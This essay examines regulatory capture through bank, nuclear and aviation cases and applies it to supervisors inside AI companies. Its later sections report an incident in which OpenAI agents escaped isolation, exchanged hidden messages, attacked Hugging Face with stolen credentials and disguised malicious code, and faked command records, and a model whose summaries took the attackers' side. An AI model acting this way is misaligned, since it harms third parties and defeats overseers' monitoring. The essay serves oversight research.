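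One dispute concerned a January 2012 deal with the Spanish bank Santander. Goldman agreed to hold some of the bank's shares in its Brazilian subsidiary for a few years and then return them. This reduced the capital Santander needed when European regulators were demanding more, and Silva said Goldman earned a $40 million fee. He told his team that the deal was "legal but shady". Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to obtain a statement from the New York Fed that it did not object, and the team planned to press Goldman about it. At the meeting, a Goldman executive said the clause was for Goldman's own benefit, and the examiners moved on. Afterwards, one of them worried that too many questions might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals, although banks must legally give the New York Fed any information it asks for.

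The other dispute was over whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Segarra spent most of her time at the bank examining this question and concluded that it did not. One Goldman executive had told examiners that "there is no one policy per se", and the executive responsible for managing conflicts said that the bank had no definition of a conflict of interest. In April 2012 Segarra presented her finding to legal and compliance specialists posted at other banks. According to her and one other examiner present, they agreed. In May a member of the Goldman team pointed out that the bank's published code of conduct had a section on conflicts. Silva then pressed Segarra for 40 minutes to drop her conclusion and say instead that Goldman had "basic pieces of a policy" that needed dramatic improvement. She refused, but said that her superiors could overrule her conclusion once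 she had submitted it. Silva dismissed her a week later.

The New York Fed (2014) replied that it had dismissed her entirely because of her performance, not for raising concerns about a bank. It noted that she had never been an examiner before and had demanded $7 million to settle her legal complaint, and said that senior staff had taken her concerns seriously and passed them upward. A judge threw out her lawsuit because the facts did not fit the statute, without deciding who was right. The recordings partly support the complaints about her manner, since she sometimes interrupts people, including her bosses, although a former colleague called her "a breath of fresh air". On the finding itself, two compliance experts told ProPublica that the code of conduct would not count as a firm-wide policy under the Fed's guidance, but a senior Fed committee overruled her. According to Truthout, which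 republished ProPublica's account of the hearing, Dudley did not tell senators what evidence the committee had considered.

This episode fits poorly with the idea that Goldman had won over its supervisors, although much of it looks like deference. Silva plainly disliked the Santander deal, and he told his team that Goldman's reluctance to help rescue Lehman Brothers in 2008 had disappointed him. He had never before been part of a team inside a bank. He backed down on Santander largely because, as he put it, the New York Fed's general counsel "reined me in" for fear of claiming powers the Fed did not have. Dudley similarly told the Senate Banking Committee that the Fed's lawyers thought the deal was legal, that Santander had disclosed it, and that the Spanish regulator did not object. The Fed did make Goldman tell Santander that the Fed had never approved the deal. Weak powers, or at least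 a cautious reading of them, explain the episode about as well as capture does.

The disagreement over conflicts of interest is more suggestive of capture. Specialists who worked at other banks agreed with Segarra, while people on the Goldman team did not, as one would expect if working at Goldman made examiners more lenient. But the Fed's lawyers, who did not work at Goldman, also sided with the Goldman team. Beim suspects a material motive as well, since Silva took a job at GE Capital in 2013. He asks how the possibility of such a job could not have been at the back of Silva's mind, but offers no evidence that it was.

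### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults. The losses came from its Chief Investment Office, whose main job was to invest the bank's spare deposits safely. Journalists called the trader responsible the London Whale because his positions were so large. The face value of the office's credit derivatives had grown from $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March 2012.

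The New York Fed's supervisors had identified the office as a risk years earlier. They planned a review of its trading in 2008 and an examination of its governance and risk management in 2010. In between, a Federal Reserve team examining several banks at once recommended a full examination. The New York Fed carried out none of the three, and its staff learned the size of the positions from newspapers in April 2012.

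The Federal Reserve's inspector general investigated why in *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014). The report found that the supervisors were short of staff during and after the financial crisis, and had trouble making a case for more people because JPMorgan was healthier than its rivals. Nobody had to record a reason for dropping a planned examination. In the summer of 2011, the New York Fed reorganised its supervision and replaced all but two members of the team in about six weeks. Neither of those two had worked on the relevant risks at the investment office. A senior examiner from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which also supervised JPMorgan, said it took about 18 months to get to know the firm, even after joining an experienced team.

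Relations between the two agencies made matters worse. New York Fed staff described the OCC as "territorial" and said it had refused to let them join one of its examinations of the investment office. They assumed the OCC was covering the risks, but it was concentrating on a different, much larger portfolio, and they never told it why they had wanted to examine the office themselves. The Treasury's inspector general also called for improvements at the OCC in a separate audit prompted by the losses, *OCC Needs to Strengthen Supervision of Trading Activities* (2014).

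One criticism comes close to describing capture. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG) thought the supervisors had relied too much on a review by JPMorgan's own internal auditors, and recommended a "trust-but-verify approach". But Fed guidance encouraged examiners to use internal auditors' work, so the supervisors were at least partly following policy. The OIG also could not say whether any of the missed examinations would have found the weaknesses behind the losses. And the losses were smaller for JPMorgan than they sound, because the bank still earned $21.3 billion that year.

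Others read the episode differently. Beim had seen press reports that a New York Fed manager blocked the agency's own risk specialists from investigating the losses, and told the Senate that this sounded like another example of weak-form capture. The law professor Arthur Wilmarth uses the losses as evidence that the largest banks operate without effective control. His *Turning a Blind Eye* (2013) argues that the financial industry has achieved "cognitive capture" in Washington, where officials still believe, against the evidence, that giant banks are safer than smaller, more specialised ones. He infers this from the close ties between officials and bankers and from the policies that followed. But he also blames lobbying, political pressure and regulators' competition for the banks' allegiance, any of which could have produced the same policies without changing what officials believed.

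### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel when they found a hole the size of a football. Boric acid from the cooling water had been leaking for years and had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure water.

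Resident inspectors had worked at the plant throughout and had seen some of the symptoms. Acid deposits kept fouling the air coolers around the reactor. Rust-coloured particles clogged the filters on the radiation monitors, so staff had to change them every day or two. An NRC task force found in its September 2002 lessons-learned report that inspectors and their managers knew about such signs but did not see them as a serious safety concern. The task force concluded that the damage had been preventable. It blamed the plant's owner for neglecting safety problems, the industry and the NRC for not following up on similar leaks elsewhere, and the NRC for failing to put together what it already knew.

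The task force found several ordinary causes and did not conclude that the residents had lost their objectivity. Inspectors had little training in how boric acid corrodes steel. The regional office was busy with other plants that had worse records, and for about a year Davis-Besse had only one resident inspector. Employees of the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had also made false statements to the NRC about the reactor's condition. The company admitted this in 2006 and agreed to pay $28 million.

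Even so, cognitive capture may have played a part. The plant's staff treated the deposits as a cleaning problem, and the inspectors seem to have viewed them similarly. Davis-Besse also had a good reputation, which would have made an innocent explanation easier to accept. Joan accepted the term "coverage gap" in a similar way. But managers at the regional office near Chicago also thought well of the plant, even though they did not work alongside its engineers every day.

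The clearest leniency came from officials even further from the plant. In late 2001, after inspections had found cracked nozzles at similar plants, NRC headquarters in Maryland drafted an order that would have required Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of December, but then let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general concluded that headquarters had done so largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman rejected that finding.

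Lack of technical support remained a problem for residents long afterwards. *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (Lochbaum, 2014) cites an inspector general survey in which only 52% of resident inspectors felt they received timely, high-quality technical help with regulatory questions. A fifth could not easily tell whom at headquarters to ask. When Lochbaum taught reactor technology at the NRC, one of his students had 30 years' experience with one type of reactor but was training to inspect another. An inspector in that position would have to rely heavily on the plant's engineers, however sceptical he was.

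### Southwest Airlines and Boeing

Of the six cases, Southwest Airlines offers the strongest evidence of some kind of capture. In March 2007 the airline told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 of its older Boeing 737s. Aircraft that have missed these inspections may not carry passengers until they are inspected, but the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for Southwest let the airline keep flying them for about another week while it caught up. The inspections found cracks in six of them.

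Two other FAA inspectors, Charalambe Boutris and Douglas Peters, objected and eventually took the matter to Congress, which held hearings in April 2008. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the FAA office had developed an "overly collaborative" relationship with the airline. The official knew about both the violation and the rule, so ignorance cannot explain the decision.

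It is harder to say whether he had adopted Southwest's view of the risk. He may have been doing a favour for a former colleague, since the airline's manager for dealing with the FAA had once been an inspector in the same FAA office. FAA policy also encouraged cooperation. Airlines could avoid a penalty by reporting their own violations, and since 2003 they had been able to appeal against an inspector's decision under the agency's "customer service initiative". Supervision from above was also poor, as the office had not reviewed Southwest's system for carrying out mandatory inspections since 1999. Boutris and Peters oversaw the same airline for the same agency without becoming lenient, so whatever influenced their colleague did not affect everyone.

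The FAA, by contrast, let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Boeing appointed these employees, with the FAA's permission, to act on the agency's behalf. About 1,500 of them did such work across the company, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. One MAX airliner crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, after a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down in response to a faulty sensor.

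These delegates were not residents, because Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had faced undue pressure. Their case shows what can happen when a company employs its own overseers, but it is little evidence of whether outsiders adopt a company's views by working beside its staff.

The FAA's own officials are a better comparison. In 2020 the House of Representatives' transportation committee concluded that the crashes resulted partly from "regulatory capture" of the agency. It described cases in which Boeing objected and FAA managers then overruled their own engineers, who had worked on the technical details. One case was about protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. The managers may have sympathized with Boeing, but Congress had also been telling the FAA for years to delegate more work to manufacturers and certify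 aircraft faster. The officials also didn't have all the facts. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots would need.

### Evidence that overseers stay objective

Inquiries follow disasters, so a list of inquiries will make capture look more common than it is. Nobody investigates a resident supervisor who spends five years at a well-run plant and reports its faults accurately. A fair test would also include supervisors from periods without disasters.

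Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), reviewed the objectivity of resident nuclear inspectors five years after the resident programme began. According to its report, *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had not found objectivity to be a significant problem. In 1981 the NRC had extended the maximum posting from three years to five, arguing that there had been no trouble so far and that stationing two or more inspectors at many plants would lower the risk.

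GAO acknowledged that the NRC's methods for testing objectivity were limited. The programme was also young, and only 9 of its first 32 inspectors were still at their original plants, so few had been at one plant long enough to provide a real test. The NRC did suspend one inspector for 30 days for accepting free show tickets from a utility employee, but he was a travelling inspector from a regional office, not a resident. Such a gift is much easier to detect than a gradual change in what an inspector considers normal.

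Canada's nuclear regulator told GAO that it had kept two inspectors at each plant for about 20 years without requiring them to move, and had not identified even a potential case of lost objectivity. This is the best evidence that long postings can work, because compulsory rotation cannot explain the result. But it is a regulator's description of its own staff, given through an embassy, with no account of how anyone had looked for cases. If the inspectors' managers shared the plants' outlook, they might well have failed to notice it in the inspectors. Finding no cases in 20 years is still some evidence of objectivity, since flagrant favouritism would probably have come to light.

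People who work in financial regulation are also sceptical that capture is common. *Corrupt or Collaborative?* (Cherry and Dannhauser 2016), a study by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, reports consultants' interviews with regulators, chief executives, compliance officers and others in North America, Britain and Asia. Most interviewees thought that the media and anecdotes had exaggerated the problem, and they generally agreed that more contact between regulators and firms leads to better regulation. Many thought relations had become less collaborative since the financial crisis. American interviewees worried more about pressure from Congress than about direct influence by the industry.

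The interviewees know the work well, but both groups have an interest in the answer. Cherry and Dannhauser define capture as corruption that sacrifices the public good to commercial interests. An examiner who had honestly come to agree with a bank would not think that definition described him, and Moore and colleagues' work on auditors suggests that he would be unlikely to notice the influence. The interviews are therefore better evidence against widespread corruption than against cognitive capture. Most interviewees did say that personal relationships, as well as the quality of the arguments, matter in dealings between regulators and firms.

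The most substantial contrary evidence comes from bank ratings. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) studied 25,245 examinations of 2,593 American bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. All four researchers work in the Federal Reserve System, which gave these ratings. They built a model that predicted each confidential rating from the bank's previous ratings, its published finances and market data. The model explained 70 to 80% of the variation in ratings. They then asked whether the rest was noise or reflected something examiners had learned for themselves.

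Examiners departed further from the prediction when they were better placed to learn things privately. Ratings from on-site examinations were 0.027 of a grade further from the prediction than ratings from remote ones, or about 12% of the average difference. Ratings from examiners based more than 50 miles from a bank were 0.033 of a grade closer to it. Banks also responded to unexpected ratings. After a rating one grade tougher than predicted, a bank's assets fell by 5.9% and its capital ratio rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. On this evidence, supervisors' ratings reflect more than what a bank has already published, and being there in person helps a little.

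This does not rule out capture. An on-site examiner might give a better rating than the model predicts because she has seen excellent controls that the public has not, or because she likes the managers. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that unexpectedly lenient ratings preceded a rise in bad loans of about 0.1 percentage points, against an average of 1.3%. If the leniency mostly reflected good private information, those banks should have done well afterwards, so some of it was probably a mistake, although leniency might also have encouraged the banks to take more risks.

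Some examiners were consistently tougher than others, whichever bank they examined. Ratings were most lenient relative to the model during the 2008 crisis, strictest in 2014 after Congress had tightened the law, and more lenient again before the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and others in 2023. Changes that affect examiners nationwide at once are more likely to come from policy or the general mood than from friendships at particular banks.

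The on-site advantage was also concentrated among privately held banks. Being on-site made little difference at publicly traded banks, which include the giant banks where the Fed keeps permanent teams. The researchers compared near with distant examiners and on-site with remote examinations, but neither comparison measures how an examiner's ratings change after years at the same bank.

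## How exposed would supervisors inside AI companies be?

Supervisors inside AI companies would probably be more exposed to capture than nuclear inspectors or bank examiners, although nobody has supervised an AI company from inside for long enough to show this. Qualified supervisors are likely to know people on the company's staff and share their worries about AI. They would have no agreed measure of safety to check their judgement against, and they would need AI models, probably the company's own, to get through its records. Under present arrangements, the company could also refuse to have them back. A few things would help them, particularly that some employees are willing to contradict their companies openly.

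### Who oversees the companies now?

METR and Apollo Research have arranged for their staff to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but only at the companies' invitation. No American measure adopted so far would change that.

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The dates followed in December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when each company also aims to have an independent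 committee of its board review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, and an auditor could apparently meet these commitments without working on site.

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. The first (GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. Developers do not have to hire these organisations, which may accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess as long as it does not depend on the result.

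The second law will require AI auditors to register with the state from 2029. An auditor may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing any company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Legislators replaced those two bans with a general rule against audits by anyone whose interests or relationships could reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

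The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, is stronger. The Commerce Department would license verification organisations to judge whether each very large developer has an adequate framework for reducing catastrophic risk. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a third-party auditor would certify that the company follows its own framework. Each violation could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. The drafters seem to have had capture in mind, because the audit office that reviewed the nuclear residents in 1983 would have to report every year on the verifiers' independence from the AI industry, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Members of both parties introduced the bill in July 2026, and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

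The administration has also considered a watchdog in which the industry would have a large role. Claims Journal reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American brokerage firms under the SEC's authority. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had just published a similar plan, in which the industry would pay for a board of independent technical experts to review models. Leicht writes that many observers now expect that such a body will either never be created or have little enforcement power.

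The British and American governments each have an institute that tests AI models, but the institutes can do this without offices at the companies. For now, the nearest thing to a resident supervisor is an evaluator who stays at a company for a few days, weeks or months under an agreement with it. The best-documented stay is METR's at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

### OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face investigation

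In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the outside investigators' own account. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

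OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions about matters such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI had asked for one of the seven. On 28 July, the day before the agreement, METR had published a list of questions that a thorough outside investigation should answer. The agreement left out three topics on that list: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation were also out of scope. The investigation period excluded some of the events too, because agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after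 13 July.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI shared a much broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

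OpenAI could redact anything not already public. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from removals noted in the text. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the company's account of the wider events. The investigators did not see it before publication and did not check its claims.

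In a footnote to METR's account, the investigators say that METR's work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

The evaluators noticed the pressure and told their readers about it, which most of the professionals Moore and colleagues describe would not have done, so this isn't cognitive capture. It is closer to a material interest, except that the evaluator risks losing access rather than money. But this pressure could still lead to capture. An evaluator who softens the emphasis in report after report may eventually think the soft version is accurate, much as the advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiments came to believe their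 own valuations.

Opinions of the arrangement differ. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, writing under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and wanted the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have. Leicht complains that the evaluators got only six days and then had to explain what they had not been allowed to do. METR considers the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI did invite the investigators back twice, and gave them more data each time they found the existing data inadequate. A company with more to hide could have stopped after the first two days without breaking any obligation.

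### Would compulsory access be enough?

Researchers who study auditing have long expected this sort of pressure. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine American and European auditing regimes, including aircraft certification and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, to work out who should audit advanced AI. Drawing on earlier research, they say that auditors chosen by the company they audit are prone to leniency because they want to be chosen again. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical evaluations of models. Their comparison describes how the regimes are organised but does not measure which works best, so it supports the recommendation only loosely. The accord nevertheless relies on auditors whom the companies choose.

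Leicht thinks capture is a much bigger problem while companies can choose whether to admit evaluators. If the government required access, evaluators could risk some of the goodwill they have built, because their position would no longer depend on it.

A legal mandate would remove supervisors' fear of being shut out, but it would do much less about friendship, admiration or dependence on the company's explanations. One New York Fed examiner worried about asking too many questions even though the Fed had a legal right to Goldman's information. The FAA also had problems supervising Southwest, though it did not need the airline's permission to inspect its aircraft.

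### A small field with a shared mission

AI policy experts had already raised these softer influences in interviews for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, which Kevin Wei and colleagues published in 2024. Of the 17 experts interviewed, 15 mentioned agenda-setting as a way for the industry to gain influence, and 7 mentioned cultural capture through status. The interviews were about lawmaking and lobbying, not supervision, and they recorded what experts suspected. METR's footnote is a small piece of evidence of a different kind, because in it the people under pressure describe how that pressure affected their own work.

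Few people could do a resident's job. Leicht thinks only METR is close to being able to do all of it, with Apollo Research catching up, and worries that some of the others might be "just a few Bay Area researchers in a trenchcoat". Leicht also jokes that government security experts have never been to Constellation, a shared workspace in Berkeley for people who work on AI safety. Evaluators and the companies' safety researchers read the same papers, and many of them could do each other's jobs. California's rules on auditors' employment may be weaker partly because a strict ban on auditing a recent employer would exclude much of such a small field.

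A resident from this field might already have friends at the company when the job starts. The lenient FAA inspector at Southwest also had a former colleague there, although that may not be why he was lenient.

The shared profession also complicates Veltrop and de Haan's advice to strengthen supervisors' professional identity. A bank examiner's profession separates her from the bankers, but "AI safety researcher" can describe both a resident supervisor and the company staff she supervises, so taking great pride in her profession may make her feel closer to the company's safety team. Training would have to give her an identity as a supervisor, which hardly exists yet in this field.

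Then there is the mission. Frontier AI companies say that they want to make AI safe, and some of them ask for regulation. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of powerful models by qualified third parties, with power to block a release. Anthropic also published a framework describing what an independent evaluator should be. The evaluator should have no financial interest in the developer and should be free to publish disagreements with its risk reports. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes both at length. A resident who had spent years arguing for exactly these rules would find it hard to regard the company as an opponent. (Amodei's model for the new regulator is the FAA, whose record with Southwest and Boeing is not encouraging on this point.)

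Bauer's experiments with auditors suggest that shared values can affect judgement from the first day. Strong convictions can also protect people from capture, as Kwak suggests they do at the Environmental Protection Agency. Someone who became an evaluator because she fears AI would probably resist an argument that a safety test costs too much. She might be easier to persuade that the company has to skip the test to stay ahead of a less careful rival, because that argument appeals to the same fear.

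Status adds to this, as it seems to have done for the Fed supervisor who found a very profitable bank hard to challenge. Staff at frontier AI companies are well paid and have technical achievements that few outsiders can match. Leicht mentions that OpenAI was using an unreleased model on some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. When the people who built such a system say that a sandbox is secure, a resident with doubts may well assume that she has missed something. High pay is also a material temptation, but a resident who turned down every offer could still be affected by the prestige. Leicht expects that official recognition would help evaluators recruit, by showing elite researchers that they can have as much influence outside a company as on its safety team. Recognition might also make residents harder to impress.

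### Nothing to check a judgement against

Kwak expects regulators to rely on trust and reputation when they cannot judge an argument on its merits. Supervisors inside AI companies would often be in that position. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the main requirements in a proposed federal framework, including third-party audits and evaluations of severe risks, rely on methods that "do not yet exist".

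Without outside standards, a company's own tend to take their place. The FRONTIER Act's compliance auditor would measure a company against a framework the company wrote itself. A separate verifier would assess whether that framework is adequate. This is an important safeguard, but the verifier would also have little to rely on except professional opinion. Joan's company aimed to record 95% of its agents' activity. She could check whether it had met that target, but she would have had no outside standard for judging whether 95% was sensible.

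Talking to other supervisors would help. Carmen Segarra could take her finding about Goldman to specialists posted at other banks. There are only a handful of frontier AI companies, and some might have no resident, so an AI resident would have few such colleagues. She might also be forbidden to tell them what she had seen. Anthropic's framework would bar evaluators from disclosing trade secrets such as a model's architecture, cost or size, though it would generally let them publish anything else, including criticism. OpenAI removed details of this kind from METR's report, including some context about how the main model in the attack had been trained.

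The companies have good reasons for secrecy, since a leaked detail might help a competitor or a hostile government. But secrecy also means that the people best able to discuss a resident's doubts with her all work for the company. She can ask Tomas or his colleagues whether the gap in the records matters. A friend at a university might give her a different answer, but she can't describe the problem to him.

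The small number of AI companies also makes evaluators more dependent on each one. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients can survive the loss of one, but an evaluator that lost access to OpenAI would lose a large part of its field. But a small industry is easier to watch. Journalists and legislators already follow each of these companies closely, so a serious finding about one would be more likely to be noticed than a finding about a medium-sized bank.

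### Reading the records through the company's own models

Nuclear inspectors can read an operator's logbook themselves. At OpenAI, METR's team had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. That was more than three people could read in six days, so the team gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

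The investigators checked what they could but had to take much on trust. One agent missed a large amount of data when making a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR judges that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that people could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

Some of the errors were biased in one direction. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, under a label that made it look harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the episode, it suggested that the first had perhaps overstated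 the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

This looks much like cognitive capture, except that it affected the supervisor's tool rather than the supervisor herself. A resident who kept her distance from staff and distrusted every executive could still receive a summary written from the point of view of the system she was investigating. She would be especially dependent on that summary because the original records are hard to follow. METR found that messages and extracts made little sense without a lot of surrounding context.

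GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. About 5% of the agents involved ran on it, and most of the rest ran on an internal model that OpenAI would not let the investigators query. METR noticed no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but the investigators are not confident they would have detected one.

OpenAI also controlled how fast they could work. It limited them to 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit and, at their request, raised the limit to 400 million by the third. A less cooperative company could slow an investigation considerably without refusing any request for documents.

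A model can also miss what it is asked to find. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol scan all the transcripts for places where agents had faked the record of the commands they ran, and it found 96. METR then came across several cases the scan had missed, including one by the agent that had started the message board. The model probably had trouble following the faking because it was often complex and ran in the background.

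A search that finds nothing is therefore hard to interpret. METR found no case in which agents had successfully altered their logs afterwards, but could not rule it out. If a resident asks a model to look for unmonitored agents and it finds none, she cannot easily tell whether the search was thorough.

Using a competitor's model would at least avoid having a model investigate itself. But the company would have to send its most sensitive records through someone else's system or install that system on its own computers, and it might reasonably object to either. A different model could also share the tendency to take an agent's side. METR got somewhat better results by changing its instructions to the model, which suggests that part of the problem is fixable.

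### Whose view would a resident adopt?

People inside an AI company do not all hold the same view of risk. Leicht writes that those closest to the models say the models are not nearly aligned enough, meaning that they do not reliably act as their developers intend. Leicht also writes that employees soon disavow the answers their companies give to lawmakers' letters.

A resident's view may therefore depend on whom she works with. If she spends her days with the engineers who monitor agents, she will hear about the agents' failures and may become more alarmed. If she mostly attends meetings where executives decide on releases, she will hear more about competitors, customers and the downsides of delay. The evaluators Leicht has in mind already have a rapport with the "relevant teams", presumably the safety teams, so they seem more likely to drift toward the engineers' view.

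A resident who adopts the safety team's opinions is no longer an independent check on its work. Tomas belonged to a safety team, and it was still a mistake to accept his explanation of the gap without evidence. The resident might also report the team's side of an internal argument as her own finding, and her agency would then count one opinion twice. The agency would have trouble spotting this, because a supervisor who sounds alarmed also seems independent.

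Still, the division probably lowers the overall risk. In Joan's meeting, several people nodded and nobody objected. At a company where colleagues openly disagree about whether a model is safe, a resident can hear the strongest case against a decision from someone who knows the system, and she needs less courage to repeat it. She would lose this advantage if the sceptics resigned or stopped speaking in front of her.

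### The opposite danger

A supervisor can also lose objectivity by becoming hostile to the company. The field attracts some people who think the companies should not be building these systems at all, and a resident who knows others suspect her of capture may want to prove them wrong. A government resident with no friends at the company and little knowledge of its culture might also mistake a joke for an admission.

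Harsh judgments based on mistakes can do harm. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Claims Journal, both companies called the government's actions excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. The companies had reason to say so, and they may have been wrong. But a resident who routinely exaggerated would make such complaints more believable, and officials might then discount her accurate reports.

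METR's investigators warned that their analysis agents might have made the attackers' reasoning look too innocent, but also that the summaries might exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the attack was. Careful supervisors have to look for both kinds of mistake. A hostile supervisor in Joan's place would have reported a grave danger on Monday afternoon without asking anyone about the sandbox, and her agency would still not have known whether the agents could escape it.

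## How can an agency tell that a supervisor has lost objectivity?

No single test can show that a particular supervisor has lost objectivity. An agency can watch her work, ask how attached she feels to the firm, compare her findings with her successor's, or send a second team to examine the same matter. Any of these might justify a closer look, but inexperience and overwork can produce many of the same signs as capture.

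### The NRC's early criteria

By 1983 the NRC had written down what a loss of objectivity might look like. GAO reprinted the criteria, Chapter 0215 of the agency's inspection manual, with its review of resident inspectors. (The scanned copy seems to give the chapter's issue date as June 1986, which must be wrong, because GAO published the review on 2 November 1983.) Objectivity meant being "free from both partiality and antagonism" toward a company and its employees, so the criteria covered hostile inspectors as well as friendly ones. These were the main ones:

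| Area | Reassuring pattern | Worrying pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Tries to check what the company says | Relies on the company's word without following it up |
| Language | Uses moderate language about the company and the NRC | Repeatedly uses hostile language, or defends the company against the NRC |
| Reporting | Gives NRC managers accurate information promptly | Leaves out facts that make a problem look more serious, or less |
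| Incidents | Follows up failures and errors, outside working hours if necessary, and independently confirms the company's account | Fails to do these things |
| Enforcement | Applies NRC policy consistently | Reports more or fewer violations, or rates them differently, for no clear reason while the plant's performance stays the same |

A loss of objectivity generally appears in "a consistent pattern of events over a period of time", so managers had to look beyond single events. An inspector who accepted one unverified explanation might have been busy that day. Some of the criteria also measure ordinary competence, so managers had to allow for an inspector's experience, technical knowledge and time at the plant. An inspector could support the company's preferred solution without having lost objectivity, if the technical data favoured it.

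Joan's manager could not have concluded much from one deleted draft. If Joan had taken Tomas's word five times in a year, she would have failed the criterion on verification but passed the one on language, because "coverage gap" is a moderate phrase. The chapter dismissed an inspector's use of "we" or "my" as trivial, so it would have excused the regulator in Kwak's story who told a bank executive, "I'm one of you."

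A more serious weakness is that several criteria measured agreement with the inspector's own managers. Under these criteria, an objective inspector would generally share regional management's view of how serious an incident was and support its final decisions, so a strict inspector with lenient managers would look biased. Carmen Segarra would have failed this test at the New York Fed, as would the two FAA inspectors who objected to their office's treatment of Southwest. NRC managers were not always stricter than their inspectors, either. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the advocacy group POGO, cites a 1993 inspector general's report in which NRC inspectors said they had been dissuaded from finding violations.

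Other NRC staff dealt with the resident while they prepared periodic reviews of the plant. Under the chapter, if none of them commented on his objectivity, the agency also counted this in his favour.

### Manual Chapter 0102

A later chapter, 0102, relies mainly on oversight by managers rather than a detailed list of good and bad patterns. It existed by February 1997, according to the NRC's *Change Notice 99-010* (1999). The current version, the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, dates from 18 March 2025. The NRC (2026) still listed it in its manual at the end of August.

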